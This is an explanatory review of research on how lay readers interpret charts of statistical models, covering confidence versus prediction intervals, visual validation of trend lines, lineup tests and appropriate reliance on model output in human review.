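# How charts of statistical models shape lay people's trust and inference, and what this means for human review

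## What a model chart shows and what its reader must judge

A statistical model is a formula or procedure that an analyst fits to data to describe how quantities relate or to predict new cases. A straight line through a scatter of house sizes and prices is a statistical model, and so is a machine-learning system that sorts X-ray images. Most people see the output of such models in charts, such as a storm track on the evening news, a pair of bars in a report on a school programme, or a risk display beside a loan application. Psychologists, statisticians and researchers in information visualisation (the study of how people read and use graphics) have tested for decades how people interpret these charts. People can draw different conclusions from the same output when it is charted differently, and they may trust a chart more or less than its accuracy warrants.

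In human review, a person checks an automated analysis and can accept, correct or reject it. Some laws require it, and some organisations adopt it by choice. The reviewer may well be a lay reader, someone without training in statistics or machine learning, who cannot inspect the model's code and has to judge the model from what appears on the screen.

Suppose a company delivers meals and records how long each order takes. A model of those records can produce an estimate, such as the average delivery time over all orders. It can also produce a prediction, such as how long tonight's order will take, or a classification, which labels an order "late" or "on time" and usually gives a probability as well. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) points out that a single number can express the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. The uncertainty about a quantity is a distribution, meaning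 a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A distribution is hard to describe in a sentence, so analysts draw it and have to decide which of its features to show.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Inferential uncertainty is doubt about a summary figure, such as an average. Outcome variability is how much individual cases differ. More data reduce inferential uncertainty but not outcome variability. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) illustrates this with height. With enough measurements, a researcher can know the average heights of men and women very precisely, but individual heights will still vary a good deal around those averages.

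Statisticians measure outcome variability with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a single case and the average. They measure inferential uncertainty about an average with the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of cases in the sample. Because of the square root, an analyst needs four times as much data to halve the standard error.

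Suppose the meal company has timed 400 orders, with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√400, or 0.5 minutes. A 95% confidence interval, the usual expression of inferential uncertainty, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about 29 to 31 minutes. If the company drew many samples of 400 orders and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. A 95% prediction interval is a range in which 95% of individual orders should fall. It extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the mean, from about 10 to 50 minutes. A stricter calculation would include the uncertainty about the mean, but with 400 orders that adds less than a tenth of a minute at each end. The prediction interval also assumes that delivery times follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. Real delivery times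 probably have a long tail of very late orders, and an interval that accounted for this tail would not be centred on the mean.

If the company times 40,000 orders instead of 400, the confidence interval shrinks to 29.9 to 30.1 minutes, but the prediction interval barely changes. The narrower confidence interval doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether dinner will arrive within 40 minutes, since on these figures about one order in six takes longer than that.

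Confusing the two kinds of interval misleads readers more when they compare groups. Suppose a rival company has a mean of 32 minutes, with the same standard deviation and number of orders. If the chart shows confidence intervals, the two companies' intervals just fail to touch, and a reader could fairly conclude that the first company is faster on average. If the chart shows prediction intervals, they overlap almost completely. When one order is picked at random from each company, the first company's arrives sooner only about 56% of the time. Both charts are correct, but a reader who thinks the confidence intervals show the range of single orders will overestimate the difference between the companies. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) found this mistake even among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty.

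A reader who knows the sample size can in principle convert one interval to the other, but Hofman and colleagues note that this means mentally stretching the error bar by the square root of n, a factor of 20 for the meal company.

The two intervals are easy to confuse because analysts draw both with the same mark, a thin line through the mean called an error bar. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles that *Nature Methods* published in 2012. Error bars showed the standard error in 49% of cases and the standard deviation in 42%, and had no explanation in 5%. Even when a bar is labeled "standard error", the confidence level of its range depends on the sample size. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, one standard error to either side of the mean makes a 68% confidence interval in a large sample but only a 58% interval when n is 3.

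Stoczynski, Zis and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, showed 3,506 undergraduates in the United States an unlabelled error bar and asked what information it gave. The researchers had deliberately left out the type of bar, so the question had no single right answer. Where students mentioned a type or purpose, 27% of the mentions were of the standard deviation, 25% of the range from lowest to highest value, 6% of the standard error and 2% of a confidence interval. One student objected that the graph didn't identify the bars, but 77% of the students answered with no sign of doubt. The researchers inferred doubt from wording such as "I believe" or "unsure", so this figure may overstate how certain the students felt, but it still suggests that most readers don't see an unlabelled bar as a problem. The students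 were mostly studying biology and were probably more familiar with error bars than the general public.

Neither interval covers the possibility that the model itself is wrong. If the company timed only weekday orders, its intervals could be narrow and correctly labelled but useless for Sundays. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, call doubt about how accurately a model describes reality "ontological uncertainty" and hold that people can describe it only subjectively. This is often the main thing a reviewer needs to assess, but a chart of the model's output may not show it at all.

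### The formats

The most common chart of an average is a bar as tall as the mean, with a thin line called an error bar through its top. *Raincloud plots* lists the standard complaints about this chart, including that an analyst can exaggerate a difference by cropping the vertical axis and that it doesn't show the underlying data. An interval plot replaces the bar with a dot for the mean and keeps the line for the range.

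Other formats draw the whole distribution. A violin plot is a symmetrical shape that is widest where values are most likely, and a gradient plot fades as values become less likely. The sina plot, introduced in *sinaplot* (Sidiropoulos, Sohi and colleagues, 2017), shows every observation as a point and uses the density of the data to set how far the points spread sideways. A large group takes on the outline of a violin, while a small group looks like a plain strip of dots, so a reader can see at a glance that one group has 2,000 members and another has twelve.

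Two formats replace areas with things a reader can count. The quantile dotplot draws a predicted distribution as a small number of equally likely dots, often twenty, each worth 5%. In an example from Padilla and colleagues, the dots show how long it might be until a bus arrives. Eighteen of the twenty lie at eight minutes or later, so someone who needs eight minutes to reach the stop has a 90% chance of catching the bus. The hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the model. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) used frames of 400 milliseconds. Each frame contains only an ordinary bar or dot, so viewers don't have to learn a new mark. However, they see a finite number of frames and have to combine them in memory, which gives them an imprecise picture of the distribution.

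Readers cannot tell from any of these formats alone which kind of uncertainty a chart shows. An analyst can animate individual delivery times or the averages of repeated samples, and the averages will barely move. Quantile dotplots can also show either kind of uncertainty; *MetaExplorer* (2023), a tool for combining the results of many studies, uses them in place of confidence intervals.

Forecasters often run several models, or one model many times from slightly different starting points, and draw each result as its own line. This is called an ensemble, and it is familiar from hurricane maps. The reader infers the uncertainty from how close together the lines are. An explanation chart instead shows how the features of a case contributed to the model's prediction for that case. For a delivery predicted to take 41 minutes, the chart might start from the average of 30 and show bars for distance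 (plus 8), rain (plus 5) and the quiet hour (minus 2). The best-known versions are named after SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for computing these contributions.

### What studies measure

A researcher who wants to know whether a chart "works" can measure at least four things. The most common is accuracy of inference, which is how close a reader's answer comes to the correct one, for instance when the reader estimates how often the first meal company beats the second. *In Pursuit of Error*, by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, reviews 86 evaluations of uncertainty charts published between 1987 and 2018 and identifies 372 distinct lines of analysis. Of these, 36% concerned accuracy and only 3.8% concerned the quality of a decision, judged against a rational standard. Hullman and colleagues argue that this gap matters because a person may be able to read a number off a chart and still fail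 to use it well in a decision.

Reader confidence is how sure people are of their own answers. It is separate from the certainty shown in the model's output, since a reader may see a 90% chance of rain and still doubt having understood the display. Hullman, Resnick and Adar chose not to ask readers how confident they were, reasoning that no level of confidence in a single answer is the correct one. That objection is weaker when there are many answers, because a researcher can then check calibration, which is how closely stated certainty matches the actual rate of being right. People who repeatedly say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. The same test applies to the probabilities a model gives. Few of the older studies tested readers this way. In the survey of 86 evaluations, only 1.3% of the analyses looked at whether confidence and accuracy were related.

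Trust is a reader's stated or shown belief that a chart or model is reliable. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?*, found that most studies of charts ask for a rating, sometimes with a single question and often without defining "trust". They also describe a twelve-question scale that 179 papers had used by 2019, although its scores were higher when the positively worded questions came first. People's choices can also differ from their ratings. In one experiment they discuss, participants rated several maps for trustworthiness but did not always choose a highly rated one to guide a fire engine. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) reports that research on maps has largely inferred trust from behaviour instead of asking for ratings.

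Inferring trust from behaviour confuses it with reliance, which means following a model's output in an actual decision, whether or not one claims to trust it. A clerk with forty cases to clear before lunch may follow a system she distrusts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives for reliance that are unrelated to trust.

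For human review, none of this is worth much until someone also records whether the model was right.

| | Person follows the model | Person overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A chart that simply makes people trust the model more will tend to make them follow it more often in both cases, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who always agrees with it gets 80 correct, the same as the model alone. A second reviewer follows the model 75 times, in 70 of the cases where it is right and 5 where it is wrong, and gets 85 correct. A third also follows it 75 times but can't tell when it is wrong,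 so follows it in 60 of the right cases and 15 of the wrong ones, and gets 65 correct. The second and third reviewers rely on the model equally often, and they might well give it the same trust ratings.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal it. Agreement with a correct model does not necessarily show reliance either, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore included a procedure in which participants answer first, see the model's advice, and then can revise their answer.

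Another objection to trust as a goal is that hiding uncertainty would count as an improvement if it raised trust. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) points to chart authors who said in a survey that they left uncertainty out because it might reduce trust in their conclusions. Elhamdadi and colleagues propose "calibrated trust" as the goal instead, which a reader reaches by examining a chart critically and which may be low.

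The evidence comes from several kinds of study, each of which can answer only some of these questions. In perception tests, people see a model drawn over its data, or try to pick out a plot of real data hidden among simulated ones, and the results establish whether the eye can detect a bad fit. In inference experiments, randomly chosen groups see different charts of the same data and answer a question with a known answer, so researchers can attribute a difference in accuracy to the format. Trust experiments measure which features of a chart raise or lower trust, but they can show whether the trust was deserved only if the researchers also varied the quality of the charts or models. Filling in all four cells of the table requires a decision experiment, in which people act on a model's advice and the researchers know the right answer. Most of the participants are laypeople or paid online workers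 with little at stake. Surveys and field studies include people who use real forecasts, but researchers have less control over what else those people have seen or heard. Interviews and observation cover far fewer people and cannot provide error rates, but they can record what reviewers look at as they work and when they stop checking.

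## Perception tests of whether people can see that a model fits

In visual validation, a viewer looks at a model that somebody else has fitted, drawn over its data, and accepts or rejects it based on whether the two seem to agree. In visual estimation, viewers fit the model themselves, for example by tilting a line until it seems to run through a cloud of points. Researchers studied estimation for much of the 20th century, with rulers, string and black thread. Human reviewers do validation, which almost nobody had measured before 2023.

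### Accepting an average

Braun, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Validation versus Visual Estimation*, began with a very simple model, a horizontal line at the average height of the 100 points in a scatterplot. Some participants clicked where they thought the average lay. Others judged whether a line already drawn was "too high", "too low" or "about the same". After attention checks, the study had 86 volunteers, recruited through university lectures and mailing lists, and 82 paid online workers.

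The researchers measured a line's error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the points. With 100 points, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.198 standard deviations to either side of the average. They treated any line inside that interval as statistically acceptable. The volunteers' acceptance rate fell to 50% at an error of 0.217 and the online workers' at 0.228, both just outside the interval. Neither group was more lenient towards lines that were too high than towards lines that were too low. Most participants said they had compared the number of points above and below the line.

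Braun and colleagues conclude that people's "visual confidence interval" matches the statistical one. The match may be a coincidence, because every plot had 100 points. With 400 points the confidence limit would halve to about 0.1, and nothing in the study suggests that viewers would become twice as strict.

### Accepting a trend line

In *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024), four of the same researchers tested sloping lines. They kept data from 110 online workers, who each saw 58 scatterplots of 100 points. Of these workers, 46 judged lines as "too steep", "too flat" or "about the same", and 64 set the slope themselves with a slider. Every line passed through the centre of the plot, so only its slope could be wrong. The researchers scaled the errors so that the 95% confidence limit again fell at 0.198. When the correct slope is 0.5, slopes from about 0.43 to 0.57 fall within this limit.

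The judges accepted only about 60% of the lines inside the confidence limit, though ideally they would have accepted all of them and rejected every line outside it. They also accepted about 35% of lines with an error of 0.6, three times the limit, which is like approving a slope of 0.7 when the data support 0.5. The acceptance rate fell almost in a straight line as the error grew, with no sharp drop at the limit, and reached 50% at an error of 0.36. The personal threshold was outside the confidence limit for 72% of the judges, and 13% accepted wrong lines more often than right ones.

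Most of the wrong lines that the judges accepted were too steep. Even at the largest error tested, 0.7, they accepted too-steep lines more than half the time. Since they accepted only about a third of all lines with errors nearly that large, they must have rejected most of the too-flat ones. They also favored too-steep lines when the trend was downward. People who set the slope themselves also made it too steep, by 0.36 on average.

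The researchers conclude that people draw trend lines more accurately than they judge them. The evidence is good for large errors, because about 20% of the drawn lines missed by more than 0.6, whereas about 35% of judges accepted a line that far out. It is weaker for small errors, because half the drawn lines missed by more than 0.32, not much better than the judges' threshold of 0.36. The researchers also report that about 70% of the drawn lines fell inside the confidence limit, but that can't be right if half of them missed by more than 0.32.

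One possible reason for the difference is that judges imagine their own line, compare it with the one on the screen, and allow a margin because they are unsure of theirs. Eight participants described making this comparison. Judging took about 11 seconds per plot and drawing about 14, but participants rated judging as harder.

### Why steep lines look right

Which line fits best depends on how one measures the distance from each point to the line. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances. Orthogonal regression uses the perpendicular distance, which is the shortest distance from the point to the line.

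A chart might have four points, two of them two units left of centre, at heights −2 and 0, and the other two two units right of centre, at heights 0 and 2. The least-squares line passes halfway between the points of each pair and has a slope of 0.5. The orthogonal line is steeper, with a slope of about 0.62, and passes closer to the lowest point on the left and the highest on the right.

| | Line with slope 0.50 | Line with slope 0.62 |
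|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared vertical distances | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Sum of squared shortest distances | 3.20 | 3.06 |

Each line fits best by its own measure of distance, but least squares is the right choice for predicting height from horizontal position, because the vertical distance is the prediction error. If viewers instead judge by the shortest distance from each point to the line, a correct least-squares line will look too flat to them, and a line that is somewhat too steep will look right.

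*Beware of Validation by Eye* tested this explanation only after the results were in, but earlier work was consistent with it. In a 1981 study by Mosteller and colleagues, people fitted lines to four scatterplots by laying a transparent sheet with a line on it over each one, and their slopes were closer to that of the orthogonal line than to that of the least-squares line. *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2022) repeated the test with 35 people who drew freely with a mouse, and found the same result, most clearly when the points were widely scattered. The study recruited partly through online forums about data visualisation, so people who know some statistics probably do this too.

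In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) found that people could tell whether a noisy scatterplot was rising or falling after seeing it for a tenth of a second. When the researchers asked for a slope, people exaggerated it, and they exaggerated more as the noise and the number of points increased. In the lecture course *La perception des tendances et des courbes*, Dehaene (2025) suggests that people see the cloud of points as a solid object and report the direction of its long axis, which is the orthogonal regression line. In brain scans, judging the trend of a scatterplot and judging the tilt of an everyday object activated overlapping areas.

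This explanation accounts for only part of the bias. When the 2024 team measured the drawn lines against the orthogonal line, the average overshoot fell from 0.36 to 0.21, while the judges' threshold hardly changed.

### Adding marks to help the viewer

If people measure the wrong distance, a chart could show them which one to use. In the 2024 study's second experiment, 108 new participants did the same judging task with one of three additions to the chart. Error lines joined each point vertically to the trend line, a bounding box parallel to the line enclosed all the points, or a shaded band showed the 95% confidence interval. When the trend line was wrong, the researchers rotated the band along with it.

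| Addition | Error at which half the viewers accepted the line | Gap between "too steep" and "too flat" thresholds (upward trends) | Seconds per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | not given | 10.9 |
| Error lines | 0.19 | 0.02 | 12.6 |
| Bounding box | 0.25 | 0.19 | 10.0 |
| Confidence band | 0.30 | 0.35 | 9.2 |

Error lines nearly removed the steepness bias for upward trends and reduced it for downward ones. With error lines, viewers' threshold was 0.19, which seems almost ideal compared with the confidence limit of 0.198. But viewers reached it by rejecting more lines of every kind, and they accepted even the exactly correct line only 60% of the time. They also found the task hardest with error lines. With the bounding box or the confidence band, viewers rejected slightly more wrong lines but did not accept more correct ones.

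Of the three additions, readers are most likely to see the confidence band in practice, and it left the bias largely in place. Software computes the band around whatever model the analyst has chosen, so it looks just as tidy when the line is wrong. The researchers deliberately did not explain any of the additions, and a short lesson might have improved the results.

### What else makes a fit look good

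Viewers also react to features of a chart that have little to do with whether the model is right. In *Visual Model Fit Estimation in Scatterplots* (Reimann, Blech and colleagues, 2021), 62 people rated how well points fitted a line. Ratings fell steeply as the scatter around the line increased, although each further increase mattered less than the one before. In a second experiment, the researchers shifted the points to lie mostly above or mostly below the line. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), which revisits the study, describes three sizes of shift in each direction. The shift lowered ratings only mildly.

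Reviewers need the opposite priorities. Scatter often comes from variability in the outcome, not from a fault in the model, but when most of the points fall on one side of the line, the model predicts too low or too high for most cases. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Visual Model Fit Estimation in Scatterplots and Distribution of Attention*, also found that scatter influenced ratings more than slope did, and that viewers relied mainly on the centre of the plot. They could therefore miss a model that goes wrong only at the extremes.

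Dehaene describes a 1982 experiment by Cleveland, Diaconis and McGill in which people judged the association between two variables to be stronger when the axes covered a wider range, which squeezed the same points into a smaller cloud. An analyst could therefore make a model look better just by extending the range of the axes.

When people estimate a trend line by eye, outliers pull the estimate towards them. Ciccione et al. (2022) showed people scatterplots of 18 points in which up to four came from a different trend. People who weren't warned about the stray points included them fully in their slope estimates. A warning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In Correll and Heer's experiments on "regression by eye", online workers estimated curves and waves as well as straight lines. They were fairly accurate on many standard charts, though outliers and chart design affected their answers.

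Most of these experiments used bare plots. The 2024 team left out axis labels and scales and told participants as little as possible about where the lines came from, so that trust would not affect the results. Reviewers, however, usually know what the variables are and have expectations about them. People judge correlations less accurately when the axes have meaningful labels, and *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* studies this bias with pairs such as commuting time and stress. Simply showing the raw data may also raise trust in a model, which is a question for trust experiments.

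The participants in the 2024 study were mostly online workers who rated their own statistical expertise as low to middling. They had no stake in the answer, but also no queue of cases waiting, so their error rates are only a rough guide for planning a real review. More importantly, a straight line was always the right kind of model, and participants judged only its slope. Reviewers also need to notice when the data follow a curve or when the model has left out something important.

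### Choosing between explanations

Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, tested a judgment closer to this. They showed online workers data and asked how likely different explanations of the data were. In one experiment the question was whether a treatment had any effect, and in the other whether a third factor was confounding the relationship. The researchers compared the answers with a measure from cognitive psychology called causal support:

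causal support = log [ probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none ]

Suppose the meal company tries a new routing system, and 4 of 10 orders are late with it and 6 of 10 without it. If "effect" and "no effect" start out equally likely, and every possible rate of lateness is equally likely too, these data slightly favour "no effect", by about 1.4 to 1. If 40 of 100 orders are late with the system and 60 of 100 without it, the data favour an effect by about 9 to 1. A bar chart of the percentages would look the same in both cases.

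Kale and colleagues found that people did not adjust enough for sample size. Interactive charts that let people filter the data made them somewhat more sensitive to the evidence, but on average people did not do reliably better with common charts than with a plain table of counts. This counts against the idea that a good chart lets a lay reader see which model is right. The finding about sample size also adds to the doubt about whether viewers' tolerance in the 2023 study would have followed the confidence interval if the number of points had varied.

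### Plots that check a model against its data

Statisticians use specialized charts to find faults in a model. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's prediction, and a residual plot shows these differences for all cases. If the model has captured the pattern in the data, the residuals form a shapeless band around zero. A curved band suggests that the model has missed a bend in the data, and a widening band suggests that the errors are larger for some kinds of case than for others. In a predictive check, the analyst generates artificial data from the fitted model and plots them beside the real data. The two should look alike if the model is adequate.

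Such plots can reveal faults that a summary number hides. In their paper on *VMC*, a software tool for making these plots, Guo, Kale and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with a high R-squared, a common measure of the share of variation that a model accounts for. The high score suggests a good fit, but the residual plot may show that the size of the errors varies systematically. They also note that analysts have little practical guidance on building or evaluating these plots, and that even experts tend to rely on the few types they already know.

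Lay readers also face the problem that random residuals rarely look perfectly shapeless. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, point out that people nearly always see some pattern in a plot, and that it is hard to judge correctly when there is none. The same problem arises in software. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a program that scores how far a residual plot departs from a good one. Even plots from a correct model can score above zero, so the program compares the plot's score with those of plots simulated from a correct model.

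### The lineup

People can make the same comparison. Buja, Cook and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a test called the lineup in 2009, by analogy with a police identity parade. For a residual plot it works as follows:

1. The analyst fits the model and draws the residual plot of the real data.
2. The analyst simulates 19 sets of residuals that could have arisen if the model were correct, and draws each in exactly the same style. These are the null plots.
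3. The analyst places the real plot at a random position among the null plots and removes any labels that could give it away.
4. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.

If the model is correct, the real plot is just another random plot, and one viewer will pick it by chance with probability 1/20, or 0.05. A correct pick by one person is therefore about as strong as a statistical test at the usual 5% level. More viewers make the evidence stronger. If five people choose independently, the probability that at least two of them pick the real plot by chance is

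1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023

This calculation assumes that the viewers' choices are independent, which is doubtful when they all look at the same 20 plots. If one null plot looks odd, many viewers will pick it, and if none does, the real plot will get more than its share of picks. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014) correct for this in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*. In their example, the real plot showed the result of the 2012 US presidential election, and the null plots showed results that could have occurred if the polls had been accurate. Of 72 viewers, 12 picked the real plot. The simple formula gives a probability of about 0.0002, but the corrected figure is 0.0077.

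### How much viewers detect

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong. Li and colleagues measured it with 443 online workers, who made 7,974 lineup evaluations. The researchers deliberately made the models behind the real plots wrong, either by leaving out a curve or by letting the spread of the errors vary. For the main comparison, 11 people evaluated each lineup, and the researchers pooled their choices into one verdict.

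| Fault in the model | Rejected by the conventional test | Rejected by the viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

The viewers rejected only one model that the conventional test had passed. Li and colleagues regard the viewers' lower sensitivity as an advantage, because with enough data a conventional test will reject a model over a flaw too small to matter. That is a fair point about conventional tests, but the argument is partly circular, because they decided which flaws were large enough to matter mainly by looking at example plots, and human viewers are bound to do well by that standard. They acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how large a flaw must be to matter. A curve that nobody can see may still lead to bad predictions for some group of cases.

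The lineup's clearer advantage is that nobody has to specify the fault in advance. The usual test for a missing curve did much worse on a wavy pattern with many turns, because its standard setting tests for simpler bends. Li and colleagues also report an earlier comparison, *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013), in which viewers did much better than the conventional test when contaminated data broke the test's assumptions. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) says that analysts would not use a lineup in practice where a conventional test is adequate. Lineups are more useful for complicated models that lack a good test. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) applies them to models of grouped data, such as pupils within schools. In one lineup, 11 of 73 viewers chose the real plot, a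 corrected probability of 0.017, and the viewers could also say what had caught their attention.

Viewers differ a good deal in skill, but a recruiter could not easily predict who will do well. The 2014 study by Majumder and colleagues combined ten experiments with 2,321 online workers. On a lineup of average difficulty, a young American woman with a graduate degree would pick the real plot about 38% of the time, against 34% for one with a high-school education. Differences between individuals were much larger in the three experiments that measured them. One of these used box plots and violin plots. By the study's estimates, if an average viewer would get a lineup right half the time, a viewer one standard deviation above average in skill would get it right about 71% of the time, and a viewer one standard deviation below about 29%. In another, people started with almost the same skill but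 diverged over ten lineups, as some improved and others got worse. On average, people became faster with practice but barely more accurate.

### Why the lineup is an easier question

In visual validation, the viewer sees one chart and must decide whether the misfit is too large. The chart doesn't show how much misfit chance alone would produce, so viewers have to invent a threshold. The trend-line experiments suggest that they set it too loosely and measure the wrong distance. In a lineup, the null plots show what chance produces, so the viewer only has to find the odd one out and can do so without knowing what a residual is.

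A correct pick in a lineup means that the data differ visibly from what the model would produce, but the difference may not matter for the decision. If nobody picks the real plot, the model may be sound, there may be too little data, or that kind of plot may not show the fault. A lineup of the meal company's weekday orders would not show that the model is useless for Sundays. The test works only with people who haven't seen the real plot, so a reviewer who has already read the analyst's report can't take it.

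## Experiments on charts of averages and intervals

In inference experiments, researchers give readers a correct model and ask them to draw a conclusion from it, whereas viewers in the perception tests had to decide whether a model was right. In many of these inference experiments, the question is about a single case, such as one person's payoff or one round of a game. The answer depends on how much individual outcomes vary (outcome variability), but the tables and charts that scientists usually publish show how uncertain an estimate is, such as an estimated average (inferential uncertainty).

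### Economists and regression tables

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, surveyed 257 academic economists, who are far from lay readers. Each economist saw the results of a model fitted to 1,000 cases, in which a costly choice X raises a payoff Y:

Y = C + βX + e

Here C is a constant, β is the average payoff from one more unit of X, and e is random variation between cases. In one version the estimate of β was 1.001, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067, so the data left little doubt that a unit of X adds about one unit of payoff on average. But individual payoffs varied around that average with a standard deviation of 29.

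The survey asked four questions:

1. How much X does a person need to be 95% sure of a payoff above zero?
2. How much X does a person need to be 95% sure of a higher payoff than someone who has no X?
3. If X is 1, how likely is a payoff above 0.936, the bottom of the confidence interval?
4. If X is 1, how likely is a payoff above 1.001, the estimate itself?

In a normal distribution, 95% of cases lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. For the first question, the average payoff must therefore be at least 1.645 × 29, or about 48, which requires an X of about 47. The second question compares two people with independent luck, so the standard deviation of the difference is 29√2, or about 41, and X must be about 67. For the third question, one unit of X makes almost no difference against a standard deviation of 29, so the answer is 51%. The answer to the fourth question is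 50%.

In a second version of the model, R-squared was 0.25 instead of 0.50 and the standard deviation was 51, which raised the correct answers to the first two questions to about 82 and 116. One group of economists saw only a table of statistics, another saw the table with a scatterplot and the standard deviation around the line, and a third saw only the scatterplot. For questions 1 to 3, the next table gives the share whose answers were badly wrong (below 10 for questions 1 and 2, above 80% for question 3). For question 4, it gives the share who answered correctly.

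| Format | R-squared | Question 1 wrong | Question 2 wrong | Question 3 wrong | Question 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% | 84% |
| Table | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% | 88% |
| Table and graph | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% | 93% |
| Table and graph | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% | 84% |
| Graph only | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% | 91% |
| Graph only | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% | 93% |

Most people who saw only the table thought that a little X would almost guarantee a good payoff. They would have been right if the only uncertainty had been about β. They made this mistake about equally often in both versions, although individual payoffs were much less predictable in the second.

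A reader can answer the first question from the scatterplot by finding the value of X beyond which nearly all the points lie above zero. But adding the scatterplot to the table clearly helped only in the noisier version, and almost half the economists still answered incorrectly there. Those who had only the scatterplot complained that they were guessing, but they gave much better answers than those who had only the table and took about 6 minutes on average, compared with 11. Soyer and Hogarth infer that people given both paid little attention to the scatterplot.

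Senior economists did no better than junior ones when they had the table, and frequent users of regression did no better than occasional users. Econometricians answered correctly 51% of the time, against 35% overall. Only 9% of the 3,013 economists invited completed the survey, and nobody knows whether the others would have done better or worse. Soyer and Hogarth published the results in 2012 as *The illusion of predictability*.

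The economists probably did not learn to look for outcome variability from their journals. Soyer and Hogarth sampled articles from four leading journals and found 111 that used linear regression. Of these, 38% included a scatterplot and 9% reported the standard deviation around the regression line.

### The boulder game

Hofman and colleagues put a similar question to people without special training. In their first experiment, 2,351 online workers in the United States imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent called Blorg to slide a boulder farther across ice. The winner would get 250 "Ice Dollars" and the loser nothing. Players could use a standard boulder, as Blorg would, or rent a special one. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104 metres. Individual slides with either boulder had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres.

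The chance that a random case from one group beats a random case from another is called the probability of superiority. Here the difference between two slides has a mean of 4 metres. Its standard deviation is 15.3√2, or 21.6 metres, because both slides vary. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

Φ(4 / (15.3√2)) = Φ(0.185) ≈ 57%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. The same formula gives the 56% chance that the first meal company's order arrives before its rival's.

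Half of the charts showed 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. These ran from about 99 to 101 metres for the standard boulder and from 103 to 105 for the special one, and the axis covered little more than those distances. The other charts showed 95% prediction intervals, which ran from about 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder and from 74 to 134 for the special one. Anyone who mistook the confidence intervals for the range of single slides would conclude that the special boulder always slides farther.

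People who saw confidence intervals thought on average that they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder. Those who saw prediction intervals said 67%, which is much closer to the true rate of 57% but still too high. People offered 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder when they saw confidence intervals and 50 when they saw prediction intervals. For someone who cares only about average winnings, it is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50), or 17.5 Ice Dollars.

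Even the better group offered almost three times what the boulder was worth. Some of the excess may be due to the answer slider, which started at 250 to encourage people to state the most they would pay. The difference between the groups is more informative, since everyone used the same slider.

Half the participants in each group read a caption that described both kinds of interval, whichever one their chart showed. With the caption, the gap between the groups in what people would pay shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. The gap in their estimates of the chance of winning shrank more, from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. The caption corrected part of the misunderstanding, but people who saw confidence intervals still expected to win more often and offered more money.

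The second experiment, with 2,400 new participants, added two charts. One showed the confidence intervals on the longer axis of the prediction-interval chart, so they looked short and close together. The other was a hypothetical outcome plot, in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder.

| Chart | Average offer, experiment 1 | Average offer with fuller caption, experiment 1 | Average offer, experiment 2 |
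|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 80 | 72 | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, longer axis | not tested | not tested | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Animation | not tested | not tested | 49 |

The longer axis reduced what people would pay but barely changed their estimates of their chance of winning. They could see that 4 metres was short compared with the axis, but the two intervals still didn't overlap. The animation and the prediction intervals worked about equally well.

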